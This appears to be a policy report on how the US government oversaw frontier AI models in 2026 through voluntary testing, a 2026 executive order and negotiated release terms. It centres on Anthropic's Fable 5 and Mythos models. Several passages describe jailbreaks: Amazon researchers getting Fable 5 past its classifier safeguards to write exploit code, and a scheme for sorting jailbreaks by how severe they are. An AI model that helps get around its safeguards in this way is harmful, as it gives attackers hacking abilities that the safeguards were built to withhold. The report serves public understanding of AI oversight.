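# Conditional government access to frontier AI models as a form of oversight

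## Background: from voluntary testing to negotiated release

Conditional access lets a company develop or release an artificial intelligence model as long as it meets terms it has negotiated with a government. The terms can include testing before release, limits on who may use the model, and reports of problems after release. The United States began overseeing its most capable models this way in 2026, mainly in dealings with the American developers Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. No statute requires either company to take part.

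Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. After training on a vast body of data, a single model can draft a contract, write a program or look for security holes in someone else's program. The ability to find security holes tends to come with programming skill, even if nobody designs it in, so a developer often learns how strong it is only by testing the model. Governments want access before release because this ability helps attackers as well as defenders, and defenders need time to find the holes, then write and install fixes. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

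Conditional access lies between free release, where the developer alone decides when to publish and to whom, and licensing, where the developer must by law obtain permission first, as a drug company must before it sells a new medicine. Prohibition goes further and forbids the model outright. Releasing a model without permission breaks the law under licensing but not under conditional access, though the government can still offer or withhold things such as contracts, goodwill and export licences. How voluntary conditional access is in practice depends on how much officials use these to pressure developers.

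### Three meanings of "access"

Writers on this subject use "access" to mean three things, often in the same paragraph. The first is government testing, in which officials or their experts examine a model to learn what it can do. The second is customers' use of a model on terms the government has shaped, which was at stake in the 2026 negotiations over Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The third is a government agency's use of a model for its own work, as an ordinary customer.

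The three can conflict. An agency that relies on a model for its own work has a reason unrelated to safety to keep other customers from using it. Suspicion of this motive arose in April 2026.

### The public bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes abroad or to a foreign national at home. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, runs the classified benchmark that measures models' hacking abilities. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI),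 has also examined American models.

### The testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

Government testing of unreleased models predates the 2026 arrangement. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced its first agreements with developers, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

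President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), released that June, Lutnick announced the institute's new purpose and its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which omits the word "safety". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Lutnick wanted the evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also wanted the centre to look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

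On 5 May 2026 CAISI extended the scheme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI also disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which brought the number of developers in the scheme to five.

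Under the agreements, CAISI evaluates models before the public can use them and continues to assess them after release. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. They do this because when a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn something about its safeguards but very little about whether it could write one, and a user who later gets around the safeguards could use whatever ability the model has. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

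NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not list the models or give results, so the figure shows only how much testing CAISI had done. Nothing in the announcement suggests that CAISI could delay a release because of what it found; the stated aim is "voluntary product improvements".

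A former federal official gave a less flattering account of the early testing in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026). The official said that companies had done "a lot of hand holding", explaining to the intelligence agencies what they expected a model to do, but that the government now felt ready to test models on its own.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A single model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned testing into negotiation. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said in the same statement that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known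 for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Outside researchers disputed how much better Mythos was than older and cheaper models at this work. Some of their doubts were fair, but within two weeks Mozilla had used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, a result that is hard to dismiss as marketing.

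Instead of launching Mythos publicly, Anthropic gave it to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems before models of similar ability spread. Anthropic said it was continuing to discuss Mythos's capabilities with US officials, but mentioned no conditions from them. By the company's account, this first restricted release was its own decision. Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group of unauthorised users got into the model on the day of the announcement.

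Officials soon wanted a say in who used Mythos and wanted to use it themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April while the administration was seeking wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The administration sought this access even though the Defense Department had earlier declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reported that by late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around that designation.

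In the same week, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies and organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120 by The Next Web's count in *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The objection was partly about security, but Lowenkron and Anderson also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic responded that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding users continued, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

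Within a month of the launch, officials were telling a private company which customers it should not take on, while seeking to become customers themselves. They had stated a disagreement but had not issued an order, and no published rule covered the case.

### The draft order that Trump withdrew

The administration then tried to write a rule, but its officials disagreed about what it should require. Early in May, officials floated a compulsory federal review of advanced models and then backed away from it, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some officials wanted to make review before release a condition of government contracts, while others wanted to require it for every new model. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, favoured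 a process like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists also pressed for licensing, urging the president in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before release (Fortune, 2026).

The draft that reached the president was much milder. Most of the leaked seven-page text, which PPC Land (2026) describes in detail, concerned the government's own cyber defences. The contested part set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose hacking abilities passed a classified threshold. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified. Developers could give the government such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government would choose together for early use. Another clause disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

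The 90-day period became the main point of dispute. Some companies preferred a shorter one, such as 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. In the leaked wording, 90 days was the maximum period before release to trusted partners, so the public might have waited longer. Several news accounts instead described it as a delay before public release, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported it as "at least 90 days".

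This delays developers and costs them money. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the order but conceded that companies that took part would ship later than those that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to handle the queue, noting that developers had recently released six models in three months. Another reported complaint was that the window might keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests.

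The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March, had telephoned Trump that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks reportedly raised the worry that a voluntary review could become licensing in all but name, slow American developers and give China the lead. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly opposed the draft too, while OpenAI reportedly supported it. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it could have been "a blocker".

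Twelve days later Trump signed a version with a 30-day maximum, now in force as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (the "June order"). Politico called the change the AI industry's latest victory, a line repeated in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, described it more accurately in the firm's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He called it a "minor win", since the rest of the document was practically the one Trump had turned down. The signed order kept the classified threshold and the government's role in choosing the first users.

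### Main events, June to December 2026

- **2 June:** Trump signs the June order.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected users.
- **12 June:** The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them from all customers.
- **16 June:** A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish an AI centre at NIST by statute.
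- **26 June:** Anthropic begins to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations.
- **30 June:** Anthropic announces that the Commerce Department has lifted the restrictions on both models.
- **Late July:** Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that their AI tools breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.
- **3 August:** A White House official confirms that the voluntary tests are final, Rozen reports.
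- **August:** A federal judge rules that the government's blacklisting of Anthropic was illegal.
- **September:** The framework behind the tests remains unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- **6 October:** Anthropic opens three tiers of access to its cyber capabilities for security professionals.
- **October:** Proposals for strengthening the June order appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
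- **9 November:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- **Early December:** The New York Times reports that the NSA has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

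## How the June order and the August framework work

Trump's order of 2 June sets out the arrangement in one short section and leaves the working rules to the August framework. Readers can check claims about the order against the text the White House sent to the Federal Register. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended briefings on it, or heard about them, and talked to reporters anonymously.

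### Section 3 of the June order

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a way of measuring models and a voluntary process for seeing them early. Defense was to work through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The Commerce Department got only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order does not name Commerce's testing body, CAISI, which is separate from CISA.

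Section 3(a) requires the departments to develop and maintain "a classified benchmarking process", meaning a standard set of tests for comparing models, for advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defence officials. The departments may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

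The phrase "such a determination" could refer to the choice of threshold or to the verdict on a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to cover both, and objects that one official then writes the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch a mistake. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know beforehand whether their models pass a classified test, and that they get no chance to comment on the criteria, though they usually can with a federal standard.

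The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, though CAISI could still examine it under its separate agreements. Press accounts often describe the order as broader than this. For example, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes it as aimed at AI's catastrophic risks in general.

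Under section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

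The 30 days are counted back from the day the first partners receive the model. The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner. The order sets no interval between release to partners and release to the public, a point many accounts miss. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) places the 30 days before public release, and *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, refers more vaguely to release "more broadly". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the timing correctly. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government four days would still comply with the wording.

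Section 3(b) does not state what the access is for, and the words "test" and "evaluate" do not appear in it. The Congressional Research Service assumed that agencies would probe the models for offensive and defensive uses, which is the natural reading because the provision appears alongside a benchmark. But three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The order leaves limits on the government's "use" of a covered model to the framework. The framework's terms, which the public cannot read, therefore determine whether an agency may use the model for its own work during those 30 days or only examine it.

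Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement by this order, since he invoked no statute that would support one. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. These include export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

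Another general clause, section 5(c), works against developers by providing that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model, or that an agency had kept the model for 45 days, could not sue under the order. It would have to base its claim on a contract or some other law.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

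When a model finds thousands of software flaws in a few weeks, as Mythos did, several organisations may report the same flaw, some reports will be wrong, and maintainers cannot fix everything at once. To address this, Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that participants do not interfere with each other, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first, and then helps distribute the patches.

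The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The announcement came 12 days after the deadline, although officials said the clearinghouse was already operating. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before".

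Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the administration had not specified who would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection is a serious concern because a collection of unpatched flaws is valuable to attackers. Funding is also uncertain, as the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with deciding what to patch first.

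The order does not tie the clearinghouse to section 3. A trusted partner that uses a covered model to find a flaw may report it to Gold Eagle, but no provision requires this, and the clearinghouse can accept reports of flaws found with any tool.

### What sources report of the August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials briefed company staff on the framework at the White House. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present, and calls the text a "current draft", so the framework may have been less complete than the official said.

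The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Even so, the administration had no plan to publish the framework, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that it was still unpublished on 13 October. No leaked text or revised version appears to have come out since.

Most of the framework's reported contents come from an Axios article based on accounts from several people briefed on the August meetings. The table compares them with the published order.

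| Matter | June order (published) | August framework (reported, text unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI model above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Exempt, with no restriction on them once released |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides on coverage; no named reviewer for the access period | Officials from several offices |
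| Security during review | "Appropriate" terms, for the framework to set | High-security storage and detailed logs of who gains access |
| Employees | No provision beyond "insider-risk" terms | Limits on employees' access to the model |
| Stage of the model | A developer can ask about a model "under development" | As close to public release as possible |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Unclear who qualifies, including whether foreign governments do |

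The limit to closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, is the best supported of these details, because three people separately told Dahlkamp and colleagues that open models are exempt. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, had her own source for the report that terms were left undefined. The details about storage, logs and employees seem to come only from the Axios report.

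The framework's reported definition of a covered model is hard to reconcile with the order's. The order covers models that pass a cyber test, while the framework apparently covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk. If "national security risk" just means passing the NSA's benchmark, the framework narrows the order by leaving out open and less advanced models. If it also includes biological and chemical dangers, the framework goes beyond the threshold that Trump asked for. No published account makes clear which reading is correct. Axios reported that developers of less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. According to Nolan, makers of open-weight models do not know whether they could submit one voluntarily, and some worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

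The limit on employees is also ambiguous. Nolan tentatively reads it as applying to the developer's own staff, who would have to stop using their unreleased model, or use it less, while the government examined it. That would be a large change, since AI companies use unreleased models for their own work and earlier proposals for governing AI have often overlooked this internal deployment. The order suggests a more ordinary reading. It lists "insider-risk" alongside confidentiality and intellectual property among the protections that apply when a developer gives the government access. The risk there is that someone on the government's side might leak or steal the model, so the limit on employees, like the logs, may only restrict which officials can open it. Both readings fit the few words that sources have passed on, so it would be premature to cite the framework as a curb on internal deployment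 before the text is public.

The reason for preferring near-final models is clearer. Developers save many intermediate versions during training, and a finding about one of these may no longer hold for the product. A near-final model's safeguards are also closer to those customers will face. But this means testing starts late, when the company has a launch date, perhaps customers waiting, and only a few weeks to change anything.

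### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a new closed model to trusted partners on 1 October, and the model is very good at finding software flaws. The government could then have access to it from 1 September at the earliest.

The developer has to contact the government well before that, because the access period applies only to covered models and someone must first decide whether this one is covered. Suppose it does so in early August. No public rule limits how long the NSA may take to answer. It is also not public whether the agency needs to run the model itself or will accept the developer's own test scores, or whether days spent on the benchmark count towards the 30. Levi and colleagues advise developers to have staff with security clearances, because the process is classified.

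If the model is not designated, section 3 offers nothing further, and the developer can release the model as it likes, subject to other laws and any agreement it has with CAISI. If the model is designated, the developer has no published route of appeal, though the designation does not by itself oblige it to do anything. If training continues through August, the model ready on 1 September may be stronger than the version the NSA judged, and no public rule provides for a second assessment.

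On 1 September the developer gives officials the model, or access to it, on agreed terms. Ropes & Gray, writing before the framework existed, urged companies to study those terms carefully before opting in, because the access window exposes their intellectual property just before a launch. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to face more probing questions about how they built and trained the model. It also warned that storing sensitive details of several companies' models on federal systems would attract attackers. The reported storage and logging rules are presumably meant to reduce that risk. It is not public whether the government receives a version with reduced safeguards, as CAISI often does.

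Now suppose that on 15 September the testers find that the model can break into a well-defended bank network without human help. The nearest thing to a published rule is the line in section 3(a) about sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate". No public rule requires the testers to report the result to the developer, requires the developer to fix the problem, or moves the date of 1 October. Section 3 gives officials no power to block the release, because 3(c) rules that out. Officials can ask for a delay or stronger safeguards, refuse to agree on the partners, or turn to another law, as the Commerce Department did in June. Several offices are involved, and it is unclear whose request would count as the government's. The framework may contain a procedure for all this, but none of the people who described it to reporters mentioned one.

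The testers might also not finish by 30 September. No public rule extends the period in that case or treats their silence as approval.

During September the two sides also settle the list of partners. The order states the purpose, which is the security of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get access to tools of this kind. It contains no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no way to break a deadlock. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June, before the framework was complete, gives some idea of how the choice can work. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a statement that the company started with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It is unclear from that wording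 whether officials could remove a partner from the list. Conner listed among the open questions whether the framework prevents a developer from sharing its model with foreign governments, which matters to a company that also works with UK AISI.

On 1 October the partners receive the model and the period in section 3(b) ends. No published rule sets how long the public must wait after that. If the partners had the model for six weeks before everyone else, the public would get it on 12 November, 72 days after the government did. The order's wording would also allow the developer to release it to all customers on 2 October. In either case, a reader who thought the 30 days were counted back from public release would have expected the public launch on 1 October.

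The developer could have declined at any point, by not requesting a determination, keeping the model to itself in September or choosing its partners alone. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as a possible gap in the scheme, along with narrow criteria and a review too short to find the risks. Levi and colleagues found no penalty for staying out, but thought a company that did so might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners for other models. The consequences would depend on the officials who dealt with the refusal. A person familiar with the discussions, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

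Section 3 does not cover the period after release. If the developer learned on 20 November that users had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, the order would not require it to tell anyone. A duty to report could come from the unpublished framework, another law or a separate deal with the government, such as the one Anthropic made in June to get its models back on the market.

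## Three negotiations: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and cryptography research

Officials negotiated over the release of two models in June and July 2026, before the August framework existed. The talks with Anthropic began with a legal order and those with OpenAI with a request. A third negotiation, about research into breaking encryption, started that summer and stayed secret until December.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

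On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against dangerous hacking tasks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would have the hacking ability of Mythos. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails" in a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026).

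The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop the model from answering requests that look harmful. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they let through. A minor jailbreak lets through only requests in the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Much of the June dispute was about the severity of a jailbreak Amazon had found.

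Officials knew the release was coming. Anthropic maintained that the government had explicitly approved it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. It is unclear how much weight such an approval carried. The June order, then a week old, gave no official the power to approve a release, so none could promise that the approval would last.

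Anthropic and the administration had also fallen out over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and later learned that the company had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, which would mean the push began before anyone reported a jailbreak.

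### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers were testing Fable the week it launched. They got the model to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked, and they told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. By Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

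The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls.

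News Times (2026) reprinted the central passage, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included foreigners living in America, among them some Anthropic employees. Lawyers soon questioned whether the statute Lutnick relied on covers models that customers use remotely.

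Under this wording, Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers worldwide, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have intended this. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick after reading the letter and realising that the models would have to come down, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

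### The talks and the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

Herrera and Nolan reported on the evening of 18 June that both models were still offline. Some accounts wrongly date the models' return to that day. Politico had reported the same day that a deal was in the works, and an Anthropic executive in Seoul had told reporters he was confident that the models would be back "in the coming days", which may explain the mistake.

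Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown became the company's main negotiator on technical questions. People familiar with the talks said that Amodei took a hands-off role and that this reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). One of Axios' sources disputed that Amodei had stepped aside, and said Brown was useful because he could go through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The specialists came from the NSA, ONCD, the Treasury, the White House science office and the Commerce Department. The US official said that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and got it to make more.

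The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which the company described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. He did not mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, which makes sense only if officials cared at least as much about who the users were as about the safeguards.

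On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after taking it down. It had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, which CAISI tested. The company accepted that the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging work more often.

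Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access immediately. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply foreign partners, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access for American and international partners in Glasswing. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the legal order ended.

Imposing the controls took far fewer people than removing them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The models returned only after the heads of various agencies approved Anthropic's changes, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

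### Why the government acted: two accounts

Anthropic at first called the order "a misunderstanding". In its statement of 12 June, it said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, after reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones, and found that they could do the same. It concluded that Amazon's researchers had got into the safety margin but no further. A company source told Reuters that the flaws had been patched before the dispute (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US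 lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

Administration officials gave several reasons for the controls. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 12 June that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks wrote in a post, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had declined the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. A senior White House official told Politico, in a passage quoted by IAPP, that the controls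 were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two sides discussed the jailbreak.

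Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy. A better classifier would address the jailbreak but wouldn't prepare government networks. If the real worry was Chinese access to Mythos, the remedy was a shorter or better-checked customer list. Sacks's explanation fits the outcome fairly well, since Fable 5 returned after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. The earlier, selective return of Mythos 5 suggests that the customer list mattered too.

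Sacks was right that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model. The company argued in a statement that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and it took Fable down only after receiving the letter. His claim that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is harder to assess. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's position at the outset was that "this is not a real issue", while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. Anthropic probably disputed that there was much to fix. It also could not have fixed the flaw to the government's satisfaction in 90 minutes, since the changes officials eventually accepted took more than two weeks.

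### What Anthropic agreed to

When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it listed four commitments to the government. Some of them extended work it was already doing.

- **Early access.** Before broad release, designated government partners get expanded access to new models and to their safeguards, so that they can test both. Anthropic staff work alongside them. The commitment covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security.
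- **Rapid notice.** Anthropic notifies the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares the safeguards it builds in response. It also sends officials its threat reports before publication and takes part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order created.
- **Joint research.** The company sets up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and provides "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power, for government testing and research.
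- **A common standard.** Anthropic works with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Alongside these commitments, Anthropic began drafting a framework for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For example, a jailbreak that works on the first try and is easy to look up, but gives the user no more than a weaker public model does, would score high for ease of use and discoverability and low for ability gained. Anthropic rated Amazon's finding low for ability gained. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind in June, so each side used its own definition of "serious".

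Lutnick's letter of 30 June sets out the terms more briefly. As Thomas and colleagues describe it, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work diligently with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to inform the government of any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to "adhere to its commitments". Anthropic's announcement did not mention this right.

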